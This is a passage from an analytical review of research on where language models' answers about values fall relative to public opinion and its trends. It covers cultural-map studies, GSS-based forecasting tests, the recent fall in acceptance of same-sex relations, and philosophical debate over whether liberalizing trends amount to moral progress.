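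A model could also get most directions right this way, since nearly all the countries moved towards the same corner of the map. This resembles the problem of a uniform lean. To address it, Daryani and colleagues tested whether the models moved each country at the right time. For each pair of successive surveys, they took the cosine of the angle between the model's step and the country's step. They averaged these cosines, then shuffled the model's steps among the periods and calculated the average again. Shuffling keeps the model's general drift but removes any match in timing, so the drop in the average, which they call the timing signal, measures agreement beyond that drift.

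The timing signal was 0.123 for Gemini and 0.085 for Claude, whose interval barely excluded zero. The signals for GPT (0.049) and Qwen (0.003) were not distinguishable from zero. The test is weak for countries with three surveys, because they have only two steps of change, which can be reordered only by swapping them. In the 14 countries with four surveys, Gemini, Claude and GPT all showed some signal, at 0.204, 0.158 and 0.101, but Qwen still didn't. Only Gemini's result held up in every version of the test. Qwen had recovered the largest share of change in the directional countries, so recovering more of the change did not mean matching its timing.

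The models had even more trouble reproducing reversals. With six reversing countries and four models, there were 24 chances to reproduce one. In seven of them, the model's path turned by at least 120° at the right survey. Chance alone would produce about eight such turns, since two steps in unrelated directions form an angle that large a third of the time. Daryani and colleagues therefore also required the model to travel at least half as far through the bend as the country did. Four cases passed: Claude and GPT on Japan, GPT on Indonesia, and Gemini on Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right survey but failed because it covered only 19 percent of the real distance.

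These results concern how well models describe societies, not how well they forecast or what their own opinions are. They may also understate what the models have learned because, as Daryani and colleagues point out, a model may have information about a country's past that a short prompt with a date doesn't bring out.

### Where do models' own answers fall?

Tao and colleagues' study of the cultural map comes closer to models' own answers, because the five OpenAI models chose answers themselves instead of estimating percentages for a population. The prompts still gave the models a role, such as a "typical person" or a "world citizen", but these roles are broad and leave a lot to the model's defaults.

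Those defaults were far from the middle of the 107 countries and territories on the map, which is roughly where a typical human's answers would fall. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands, GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden and GPT-4 to Australia. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the traditional axis, with no consistent movement from older to newer models.

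Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from the countries' real positions from 2.42 to 1.57, in units larger than those of the 40-country study. But for Finland, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's answers were much closer to those of real Finns when no country was mentioned than when it was told to answer as a Finn.

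Newer studies have found the same lean in other models and with other methods. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It examined the values in models' replies to ordinary prompts and the replies people preferred. People varied widely, even within the United States, but all 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

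In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) replaced survey questions with practical dilemmas. For example, instead of asking how important religion is, they described a company that might replace religious holidays with elective ones and made the model support or oppose the change. They measured the probability the model assigned to each option across 300 such scenarios. All three models tested were small (three to four billion parameters), and all leaned further towards secular and self-expression values in the scenarios than in direct survey questions.

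The scenarios avoid some problems with direct questions. One model, Llama, refused up to 30 percent of the direct questions under one prompt, and 40 percent of another model's direct answers were in the middle of the scale. But national surveys didn't include these scenarios, so the results can't show how far the models are from the public. Dang and colleagues did give matching questions and scenarios to 65 people from Vietnam. For six of the ten values they measured, people's survey answers predicted their choices in the scenarios.

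Nothing here shows that models' own answers lie beyond those of every surveyed country. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo were each within 0.25 units of a real country on the map. Daryani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues as evidence that model responses fall outside the range of global data on standard psychological measures. But that study had models simulate people's well-being, so it concerns errors in describing people, not the models' own opinions.

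### How far does this lean match the trend?

Most of the countries that Daryani and colleagues studied had moved towards secular and self-expression values, and GPT-4o's default answers are further in both directions than the average country's. This hints that the model's opinions may follow the long-term trend.

Two signs are very weak evidence of directional agreement, and these two aren't independent. When Dang and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to push its answers along one axis, its position on the other usually shifted too, similar to how the two axes are correlated in human survey data. A uniform liberal lean would also put a model in this part of the map.

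A better test would compare a model's answer to each of the map's ten questions with the trend on that question. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) already reports some of the answers needed, collected in May 2026 from models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Tao and colleagues' method with prompts in several tones. A liberal lean has an obvious direction on some of the questions, such as those about abortion and homosexuality, but not on others, such as those about happiness and trust in other people. Ten questions are too few for a convincing result on their own, but they would show whether the lean is confined to the questions where public opinion has moved.

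### How the results can fit together

The same model could match the latest survey wave in one study, lag behind it in another and lean ahead of it in a third, because researchers ask it for different things. Suppose three surveys in one country, taken fifteen years apart, found 40, 50 and then 60 percent in favour of closing city centres to cars, and researchers then put three versions of the question to a model.

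| What the prompt asks for | Model's answer | Closest survey | Difference from latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people in general would answer | 62% | Latest | +2 |
| How people in this country would answer | 54% | Middle | −6 |
| The model's own answer | 70% | Latest | +10 |

A study like Liu, Kaneko and Chu's would use the first answer and conclude that the model reflects present-day opinion. A study like Daryani and colleagues' would use the second and report a lag of fifteen years. Using the closest survey exaggerates the lag if support rose steadily, because support would then have passed 54 percent only nine years before the latest survey. A test of directional agreement would be based on the third answer and show that the model leans in the direction of the trend.

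Real models could combine these results differently. A model might describe a country perfectly but still give opinions that were common there in the past, or its opinions might be ahead of the public's on some questions and behind on others. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same models all three versions of the same questions, and nobody seems to have done that yet.

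## How often do attitude trends continue?

A model whose answers lean in the direction of a past trend is ahead of the public only if the trend continues. To see how often trends continue, researchers can pick a past cutoff year, estimate each trend from surveys up to that year, and check it against later surveys. Forecasters call this a holdout test because they leave the later surveys out of the estimate.

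### Three simple forecasts

The simplest forecasts start from the survey in the cutoff year, $T$, and add the same amount for each of the $h$ years that follow:

$$\hat p_{T+h} = p_T + c\,h$$

A forecast of no change sets $c$ to zero. A straight-line forecast uses the slope of the trend up to the cutoff. A cohort forecast uses only the yearly change that comes from younger cohorts replacing older ones.

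The GSS item on sexual relations between two adults of the same sex shows how well each can do. The table gives the percentage who say such relations are "not wrong at all". The results and slopes up to 2022 come from the raw answer counts in *homosex*, a page of yearly results for this item. The cohort forecasts use Kranjac and Wagmiller's replacement estimates for their latest period ending by the cutoff. The 2024 result comes from the preprint *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026).

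| Cutoff and target | No change | Straight line | Cohort replacement | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 2002 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| 2002 to 2018 | 33 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| 2010 to 2024 | 42 | 53 | 49 | 55 |
| 2021 to 2024 | 62 | 65 | 64 | 55 |

Each method comes closest at least once. The straight line does very well from 2010, but the surveys up to 1991 gave no sign that acceptance would double in the next eleven years, and those up to 2021 gave no sign of the 7-point fall over the next three years.

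### Counting the trends that continued

The share of trends that continue also depends on the cutoff. Ghenis reports six GSS items for enough years to try two cutoffs, 2018 and 2021. The table shows the change in the share of people giving the liberal answer before and after each cutoff, in percentage points.

| Liberal answer | 2010 to 2018 | 2018 to 2024 | 2010 to 2021 | 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
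| Same-sex relations are not wrong | +15 | −2 | +20 | −7 |
| Premarital sex is not wrong | +9 | +3 | +13 | −1 |
| Too little spending on racial issues | +22 | −5 | +18 | −1 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | +6 | +10 | +12 | +4 |
| Gun buyers should need a permit | −2 | −2 | −7 | +3 |
| Opposes the death penalty | +5 | +3 | +12 | −4 |

With a cutoff of 2018, four of the six items kept moving in the same direction. With a cutoff of 2021, only abortion did.

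Part of this difference is a statistical artefact, because any error in the cutoff survey affects both the old trend and the later change. If opinion never moved, three equally noisy surveys would show two changes in the same direction only a third of the time. The 2021 round is an especially risky cutoff because it used a new method and had a very low response rate.

Trends look more stable across larger sets of items. In Strimling and colleagues' worldwide profile, earlier rates of change predicted later ones fairly well, but with a correlation of 0.66, many individual trends could still stop or reverse.

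A trend can also continue as forecast for a few years and then reverse. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, Charlesworth and Banaji (2022) used more than 7.1 million tests taken by Americans on the Project Implicit website. These include implicit tests, which measure how quickly people pair groups with words such as "bad". The trends from 2017 to 2020 largely matched forecasts based on data from 2007 to 2016. Charlesworth had earlier forecast that anti-gay bias would reach zero between 2025 and 2045. But a later working paper in the same series, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024*, reports that bias rose over those years. Visitors to the website aren't a random sample of Americans, so a change in who visits could explain some of these changes.

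### A language model as forecaster

Language models might forecast better than a formula because they are trained on text about the events and arguments that influence attitudes. Ghenis tested this on 16 GSS items. He gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, the survey results up to 2010 and asked it for a single percentage for 2024. Its forecasts were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change.

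| Item | 2010 | Model's forecast | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 48 | 60 | 68 |
| Too little spending on health | 60 | 80 | 74 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Too little spending on racial issues | 34 | 37 | 51 |
| Most people can be trusted | 33 | 31 | 25 |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32 | 30 | 40 |
| Calls themselves liberal | 29 | 31 | 29 |

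For 14 of the 16 items, the model's forecast differed from the 2010 figure by only 2 or 3 points, usually in the right direction. It forecast larger changes for marijuana and health spending, and these two items account for nearly half of its total improvement over a forecast of no change.

According to the preprint's text, the model forecast the right direction on 15 of 16 items, but the table marks two misses. One is the death penalty, where the model forecast a fall in opposition and opposition rose. The other is liberal identification, which didn't change. The fairest count is therefore 14 of the 15 items that moved. Forecasting that every item would become more liberal would have been right on 13 of those 15, so the model's record on direction is little evidence of skill. The model did correctly forecast a fall on the other two, trust and gun permits.

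Predicting no change is also an easy baseline to beat when most items are moving in the same direction. Raising every item by 8 points would have given an average error of 6.1, slightly lower than the model's. Nobody could have known in 2010 that 8 was the right number, but the comparison shows how accurate a forecast can be when it shifts every item by the same amount. Ghenis emphasises the comparison with no change, but he also lists a straight line among his baseline methods, which would be a harder test.

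Ghenis acknowledges that the model's training data, which ran to September 2021, may have included GSS results from 2012 to 2018 and years of news about changing attitudes. But the model doesn't seem to have made much use of those results. On the five items from the earlier table that he included in this test, repeating the 2018 figure would have missed the 2024 result by 4.6 points on average, while the model missed by 9.8. Even so, the model's predictions aren't a fourteen-year forecast, because it may have read about the first eleven of those years.

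Some of the target figures may change too. NORC's *Release Notes for GSS 1972-2024 Release 3a* (2026) list corrections to the 2022 and 2024 data for five of the 16 items, including marijuana and trust. These corrections were made in March 2026, after the preprint's date. The study was also exploratory and not preregistered, and all the items Ghenis chose had shown some change in the past.

His cleaner test covered two items and used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before NORC began collecting the 2024 answers. GPT-4o forecast that 73 percent would support legal marijuana, with a 90 percent interval of 70 to 76, and the result was 68.5 percent. It forecast that 69 percent would accept same-sex relations, with an interval of 66 to 72, and the result was 54.7 percent.

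The second forecast was worse than any of the three simple ones. For it to be correct, acceptance had to rise by 7 points in three years, faster than the average of 1.8 points a year from 2010 to 2021. The prompt told GPT-4o that it was a social scientist in 2021 and gave it results only up to that year, so the prompt didn't include the 2022 figure, which was the first sign that the rise had stopped. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested had similar trouble with reversals, even ones that had already happened.

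### Did acceptance of same-sex relations really fall?

The raw counts confirm the figures from before the fall. In 2021, 1,621 of the 2,611 people who gave one of the four main answers chose "not wrong at all" (62.1 percent). In 2022, 1,377 of 2,249 did (61.2 percent). Demo Memo's *Not Wrong at All* (2022) gives 61 percent for 2021, and weighting or rounding could explain the small difference. The counts end in 2022, so they can't confirm the 2024 figure, but NORC doesn't list this item among its corrections.

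Sampling error is unlikely to explain a fall of 7 points. If about 2,100 people answered in 2024, the standard error of the change from 2021 is 1.4 points under simple random sampling. Even if clustering and weights doubled the standard error, the fall would still be more than twice as large as the error.

The move to online interviews doesn't explain the fall well either, because almost all of the fall came after 2022, and NORC repeated its 2022 design in 2024, including the random choice of which method to offer first. According to the counts in *modesequence*, 57 percent of respondents in 2022 and 54 percent in 2024 were in the group offered the web first. If people who answered online were 10 points more accepting than those who spoke to an interviewer, a 3-point fall in their share of the sample would lower overall acceptance by only 0.3 points. The mix of methods people actually used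 could have changed more, and NORC still warns that any change since 2021 may be partly due to its methods.

Gallup's separate polls provide a better check. *Values and Beliefs* (2025) gives yearly results from 2001 onward, and *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) adds the latest year.

| Percentage of Americans | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
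| GSS: same-sex relations are not wrong | 57 | 62 | 61 | – | 55 | – | – |
| Gallup: gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 67 | 69 | 71 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| Gallup: same-sex marriages should be valid | 67 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 69 | 68 | 65 |

Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people by telephone in 2025, with a margin of error of 4 points, so the drop from 71 to 64 percent could partly reflect an unusually high result in 2022. But four lower results in a row are hard to explain by chance. Ghenis suggests that the 2024 GSS figure may be a short-term effect of a polarised election year. Gallup's results make that less likely, because acceptance fell before the election year and was lower still in 2026. The fall is probably real, although its size is uncertain and nobody knows how long it will last.

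The two surveys show different patterns by party. In Gallup's polls, moral acceptance fell by 21 points among Republicans between 2022 and 2026, by 8 among independents and hardly at all among Democrats. In the GSS, Ghenis finds a fall of 7 points among Republicans and 5 among Democrats between 2021 and 2024.

In the GSS figures, acceptance fell in every age group. It fell by 10 points among people aged 18 to 29 (from 79 to 69 percent), by 7 among those aged 30 to 44, by 10 among those aged 45 to 64 and by 8 among those aged 65 and over. The fall among young adults has attracted attention because it seems to contradict the idea that younger cohorts push opinion in a liberal direction. But if 300 people in that group answered in each year, the interval for their change runs from about −3 to −17 points, which is too wide to show that they changed more than anyone else. The gap between the youngest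 and oldest groups barely moved, from 26 points to 24. Cohort replacement was still pushing acceptance up, but people of all ages became less accepting, and that had a much larger effect.

Other evidence on young people is mixed. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, describe an analysis by Charlesworth and the psychologist Eli Finkel in which anti-gay bias rose by around 10 percent in four years, with an especially large increase among the youngest adults. Cox and his co-authors argue that polls don't show young people abandoning gay rights. In Gallup's polls, 72 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds found gay or lesbian relations acceptable in 2024 and 76 percent in 2025, a difference well within sampling error. But PRRI's *New Survey Finds Views on LGBTQ Rights Differ Strongly by State* reports that support for laws against discrimination fell from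 80 to 75 percent among 18- to 29-year-olds after 2015, while it rose from 68 to 75 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

### How the end year changes a model's score

The reversal can change a model's directional score even if its answers stay the same. Suppose Model F answers "not wrong" to a question about same-sex relations 70 percent of the time, and Model G does so 58 percent of the time.

| Period | Change in public opinion | Model F's offset | F leans with the trend? | Model G's offset | G leans with the trend? |
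|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2021 | +20 | +8 | Yes | −4 | No |
| 2010 to 2024 | +12 | +15 | Yes | +3 | Yes |
| 2018 to 2021 | +5 | +8 | Yes | −4 | No |
| 2021 to 2024 | −7 | +15 | No | +3 | No |

Model F leans with the trend unless the period covers only the recent fall in acceptance. Model G's result depends on whether the longer period ends in 2021 or 2024. The trend is positive either way, but the public was more accepting than Model G in 2021 and less accepting in 2024, so the sign of the model's offset changes.

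The size of the lead also depends on the period. On this item, Model F is 4.4 years ahead of the public if the period runs from 2010 to 2021, and 17.5 years ahead if it runs to 2024. The estimate increases because the offset grew and the measured trend slowed.

Comparing attitudes over a long enough period can hide the reversal. NORC's *Acceptance for Gay and Lesbian People Grows in the US* describes a separate poll that compared 1985 with 2024. The share of adults who had no problem with same-sex relations grew from about a third to about two thirds. That share could still have fallen recently, because two surveys 39 years apart can't show what happened between them.

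### Predicting values from older text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to test prediction over longer periods by using language models in place of people from the past. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 on text from each of nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st. They then asked each model thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and summarised its answers as 19 numbers.

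In the PG-Predict task, a training method is given the preferences of one century after another and must produce a model with values close to those of later centuries. The score is based on how similar the model's 19 numbers are to those of the later centuries, with more weight on later ones. One approach trains the model on the current century's preferences without forecasting. The others first extrapolate the preferences, using either a first-order or a more complex second-order method. The table shows the better of two versions of each approach, under two common ways of training on preferences.

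| Approach | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Extrapolation helped under only one of the two training methods, and the highest score came from following the current century. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that their historical models, which serve as the correct answers, had limited ability to reflect how values had changed. The texts were almost entirely in English, and nobody can survey people from the 15th century to check the models' accuracy. The study is best read as an early design for such tests, and its results provide little evidence about how predictable public opinion is.

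*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3, which was trained on text published up to October 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers told the model to answer as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and asked it about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. In 84 percent of cases, the difference between the simulated groups matched the difference that later surveys found between real liberals and conservatives. When the researchers asked for reasons, many of the answers cited freedom, safety or trust in institutions.

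GPT-3 couldn't have memorised the answers, so the result is good evidence that older text can contain clues about how people will react to a new issue. But matching a gap between two groups is easier than predicting where average opinion will go. Guessing that liberals would favour every precaution might have scored well too, though that guess was less obvious in 2019 than it is now. GPT-3 was also playing characters, so the result doesn't show that its own answers lean towards future opinion.

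### Reserving later surveys as a test

Because trends reverse, analysts should use the same items to report a directional score for several periods, such as 1990 to 2018, 2010 to 2018 and 2010 to 2024, and show which items change sign.

They can also reserve a later survey to test whether the public moves towards the model. On item $i$, it does if

$$(m_i - p_{i,T})\,(p_{i,T+h} - p_{i,T}) > 0$$

where $m_i$ is the model's answer. This test is biased in the model's favour if both brackets use the same survey result for $p_{i,T}$. If opinion isn't changing and the model matches it exactly, the public will still appear to move towards the model 75 percent of the time. Using a separate half of the first survey's respondents for each bracket brings this back to 50 percent.

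The 2026 GSS and the eighth wave of the World Values Survey could both serve as this test for existing models, provided the analyst saves the models' answers and fixes the scoring rule before the results come out. The 2024 GSS can no longer test some of Ghenis's forecasts, because he used its results to set the width of their intervals. His GPT-4o forecast that 66 percent of Americans will accept same-sex relations in 2030, with an 80 percent interval of 57 to 75, has not yet been tested.

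One new survey will provide little evidence about the trend on any single item. An opinion that moves 5 points a decade changes by only 1 point in two years, which is less than the standard error of the difference between two surveys of 3,000 people (about 1.3 points). Analysts will need many items or several more survey rounds to tell whether the public is moving towards a model's answers.

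## What could explain a match, and would it show moral progress?

A model could lean the same way as a trend without having learned anything about it. The lean could come from the text the model was trained on, the people who rated its answers, the rules its developers wrote, or the kinds of argument that persuade most people. Several of these causes could act together, but they would lead to different results if researchers changed one part of the training or chose different items.

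### Recent text

If most of a model's training text is recent, the model should reflect fairly recent opinion, but recent text alone can't put it ahead of the public. If the people who write online held the same views as everyone else, the model would match the public at the time its training data ended and would be slightly behind by the next survey. For the training text to explain a lead, the people who wrote it must also be ahead of the public, perhaps because they are younger or better educated.

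Researchers could test whether recent text explains a match by training two models in the same way on text that ends at different dates. If support for a policy has been rising by 5 points a decade, ending the text ten years earlier should lower the model's support by about 5 points, and its answers should stay the same on questions where public opinion hasn't changed. The historical models in ProgressGym come closest to this comparison, but Qiu and colleagues built them from Llama 3, which was already trained on modern text. A cleaner test would train a model from scratch on text written before, for example, 1990. If it still favoured positions the public adopted only later, recent text couldn't be the reason.

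### Raters and developers

When companies tune a model on human feedback, raters who are younger or more liberal than the public may favour answers they agree with. Developers can also choose the model's values directly by writing instructions for the raters or principles for it to follow.

In both cases, most of the lean should appear during tuning, so the natural comparison is between the same model before and after tuning. Santurkar and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison with two OpenAI models. Only the tuned model's opinions were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, but the two models also differ in other ways.

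Training on a large amount of modern text doesn't seem to guarantee a liberal lean on every subject. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compared Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, with national publics on whether people would object to having gay neighbours. PaLM was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. This result covers only one old model and one item, but it contrasts with the results for later OpenAI models, which Tao and colleagues placed near Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands.

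To separate the effect of raters from the effect of their instructions, researchers could tune copies of one model on ratings from different groups of people, then keep the same raters and change the instructions. If the model's lean comes from the raters, it should resemble their own survey answers item by item, including on divisive subjects where public opinion hasn't moved. If it comes from the instructions, it should be strongest on the subjects they mention.

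No published comparison seems to do this. The two releases of Grok gave different answers, which shows that opinions can change between versions from one company, but not whether new rules, raters or text caused the change. The 21 models in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* all leaned the same way, so one company's rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The companies could still have written similar rules, hired similar raters or used much of the same text.

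### Moral argument theory

The fourth explanation comes from a theory about people. Moral argument theory tries to explain why public opinion on moral issues tends to become more liberal. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions*, set out its four assumptions:

1. People often hear moral arguments in daily life.
2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to liberals and conservatives alike, while arguments about purity, loyalty, authority or government overreach matter mainly to conservatives.
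3. People on both sides agree about which arguments support which position.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument they care about.

On many issues, one position is therefore easier to defend with arguments that nearly everyone accepts. To measure this "argument advantage", the researchers ask people to tick the arguments that support each side. For a yes-or-no issue, one person's score is

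$$A = \frac{\text{number of the four kinds ticked for yes}}{4} - \frac{\text{number of the four kinds ticked for no}}{4}$$

If someone thinks that harm and fairness support "yes" and liberty supports "no", the score is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. An issue's score is the average over everyone who judged it. In a survey of 215 people about 27 issues, liberals' and conservatives' scores had a correlation of 0.92. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) also found broad agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom.

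A simplified version of the theory shows how an argument advantage could move opinion. Let $p$ be the share of people who hold the better-supported position. Suppose people who disagree meet at random, and that these meetings convert people to the position at rate $a$ and away from it at rate $b$. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (a-b)\,p\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(p) = a-b$$

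The log-odds of support rise by a constant amount, $a-b$, each year. If $a-b$ is 0.03, a position held by 40 percent of people reaches 62 percent in thirty years. If the two sides have equally persuasive arguments, support stays at 40 percent.

In the researchers' computer model, liberals respond mainly to the widely accepted arguments, so their discussions favour the position with the advantage. Conservatives respond equally to both kinds of argument, so discussions among them have no net effect, and conservatives change their opinions only because they sometimes talk to liberals. The position with the advantage is therefore more popular among liberals throughout, and conservatives move towards it more slowly.

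In 2019, Pontus Strimling and his colleagues tested the theory on 44 years of GSS data. Positions better supported by harm and fairness arguments were more popular among liberals. They also gained ground among both liberals and conservatives, and they gained it faster when those arguments favored them more strongly. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives the number of issues as 74. In it, Strimling explains that opinion on same-sex marriage changed quickly because the arguments for it rest on fairness, while those against it rest on authority and purity. Opinion changed more slowly on euthanasia and a ban on pornography because both have powerful arguments on each side.

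Later studies tested parts of the mechanism. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Arguments about care and fairness could persuade people across the political spectrum, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity persuaded conservatives. Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold liberal opinions, especially opinions with a large argument advantage. Discussion made little difference among conservatives. This fits the theory, although committed liberals may just talk about politics more.

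One weakness is that people rated the arguments after most of the opinion changes had happened. Decades of campaigning may have made the fairness arguments for winning positions more familiar to everyone, including opponents. Forecasts avoid this problem. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) gives predictions for the next GSS results, made before their release, and others for the years up to 2030. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the theory has accurately predicted changes from one wave of a poll to the next. But the same group of researchers ran all these tests, and the theory gives no reason to expect the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations that the 2024 GSS recorded.

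### Why a liberal lean and the trend go together

If the theory is right, the argument advantage $A_i$ on each item influences both the trend $t_i$ and the gap between liberals and conservatives $h_i$. Suppose a model also favours positions with widely accepted arguments, so that its offset $d_i$ depends on $A_i$ too:

$$t_i \approx g A_i, \qquad h_i \approx c A_i, \qquad d_i \approx k A_i$$

Combining the first and last of these gives $d_i \approx (k/g)\,t_i$. The model's offsets are proportional to the trends, even if nothing in its training showed how opinion changed over time. A model that simply imitates liberals would also have offsets proportional to the trends, because the trends and the political gaps both follow the arguments.

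Such a model would pass a test for a uniform lean, and controlling for the political gap couldn't expose it.

Models might favour these positions because of the reasoning in their training text, or because developers tune them to avoid harm and unfair treatment. If tuning is the reason, the fourth explanation overlaps with the ones about raters and rules. To separate the explanations, researchers need items where the arguments favour a position but public opinion is moving away from it. One example is equal rights for immigrants, which widely accepted arguments favour but which lost support in the worldwide study by Strimling and colleagues.

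| If the lean comes from | Is it there before tuning? | Does it appear on divisive items that haven't moved? | Expected answer on equal rights for immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by people ahead of the trend | Yes | No | Less supportive than the public |
| Liberal raters | Little or none | Yes | More supportive |
| Developers' rules | Little or none | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |
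| Widely accepted arguments | Possibly | Where the arguments favour one side | More supportive |

Eriksson and colleagues have argument scores for 81 GSS items. An analyst could regress a model's offsets on both these scores and the trends. If the trend coefficient fell to about zero, the arguments would be enough to explain the match. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Huemer's argument from liberalization

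None of these explanations settles whether the trend is morally significant. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that it is. He defends moral realism, which he describes as the view that people can know some objective moral truths. By "liberal" he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence.

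His evidence covers centuries. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has now outlawed slavery, which many societies once accepted. No country in 1800 was a real democracy by modern standards, and now about half of all countries are.

Huemer argues that random drift is unlikely to explain this pattern, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Natural selection is too slow, because racial segregation laws in the United States lasted until the 1960s and no gene for racism could have vanished since. Economic change might explain the end of slavery, but he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate causes also produced women's suffrage, democracy and opposition to torture. He concludes that the best explanation is that societies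 are gradually discovering that liberal values are correct, much as they came to agree about the age of the Earth.

Huemer also describes how this could happen. In each generation, some people are slightly less biased than the rest, but their views can go only a little beyond their society's norms. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists. Huemer thinks such reformers tend to argue better and have more influence than their opponents, so the norms shift a little and the next generation can go further. This explanation doesn't require moral facts to physically cause anything. If slavery is unjust and moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, its abolition was likely.

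### Objections and replies

One objection is that societies didn't reach these values independently. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) compares them to neckties, which people wear in many countries because the fashion spread, not because ties are objectively correct. Countries have also influenced each other's laws, and campaigners for one cause have borrowed arguments from other causes.

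Huemer's discussion of science suggests the reply that copying a belief is harmless if the original belief had a good source. Most people learned the age of the Earth from someone else, but they still know it, because scientists worked it out by a reliable method. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that realists still have to show that moral beliefs have such a source, since views can converge through causes other than reasoning.

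Growing wealth is one such reason. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in Overcoming Bias' *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress* that people may seem more moral because they have become richer and safer, which makes it easier to act morally. Huemer had already considered whether people have genes that make them liberal when they are secure. He replied that aristocrats were secure but oppressed everyone else, and that it isn't clear why such genes would have spread. Hanson answers in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* that nobody can fully trace how genes produce values in different cultures, so this gap in the explanation isn't a strong reason to reject it.

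Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a more detailed alternative. Most people dislike being abused by those in power, so they demand better treatment when they can. He argues that hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males for this reason, that farming brought hierarchies back, and that later liberalization was partly a return to older norms. As societies become safer, people also find it easier to empathise with others. On his account, neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so we'd expect convergence whether or not realism is true. A realist could respond that people who suffer an injustice are often well placed to recognise it, but that claim needs a separate argument.

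Survey trends also fit Huemer's account less well than his historical examples do. He writes that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction, but immigrants' rights are one. He also cites adultery, once punishable by death and now grounds for divorce, as a case of softening attitudes, though acceptance of it has fallen in recent decades. A few decades of survey data can't refute a claim about centuries, and for the same reason a model that matched GSS trends would provide little support for it.

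Even Huemer doesn't treat every lasting trend as progress. According to *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), he excludes the growth of government regulation and redistribution. Anyone who counts some trends as progress but not others needs a reason beyond the direction of change.

### Is a trend evidence or only a description?

Opinion can move because of wealth, fashion or political power, which is a reason to treat a trend as only a description. Hanson also points out that we judge past practices by current standards, so even random drift could look like progress. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi identifies progress by the process of change and not by its outcome. Fuerstein (2025) argues in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* that her approach can't identify progress without favouring liberal values from the start. Trends also reverse, so if the latest one showed what was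 right, the moral status of same-sex relations would have changed when public acceptance began to fall.

Some causes of change in public attitudes also improve people's judgement. People may hear better arguments, listen to groups they used to ignore, or find that the harms they feared didn't happen. A trend that came about this way gives some reason to take the newer view seriously. How strong that reason is depends on the trend's history, so each item needs its own investigation.

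Moral argument theory leaves the matter open, because a realist can say that arguments about harm and fairness persuade so many people because they are good reasons, and an antirealist can say that they appeal to concerns most people happen to share. Sauer and colleagues also describe a worry for anyone who believes in progress: if earlier generations were badly wrong about morality, we may be too. A model that learned from us could share our mistakes.

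### What a model's agreement could add

Let $C$ mean that a moral position is correct, $T$ that the public has moved towards it, and $M$ that a model leans towards it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(C\mid T,M)}{P(\neg C\mid T,M)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(T\mid C)}{P(T\mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(M\mid T,C)}{P(M\mid T,\neg C)}$$

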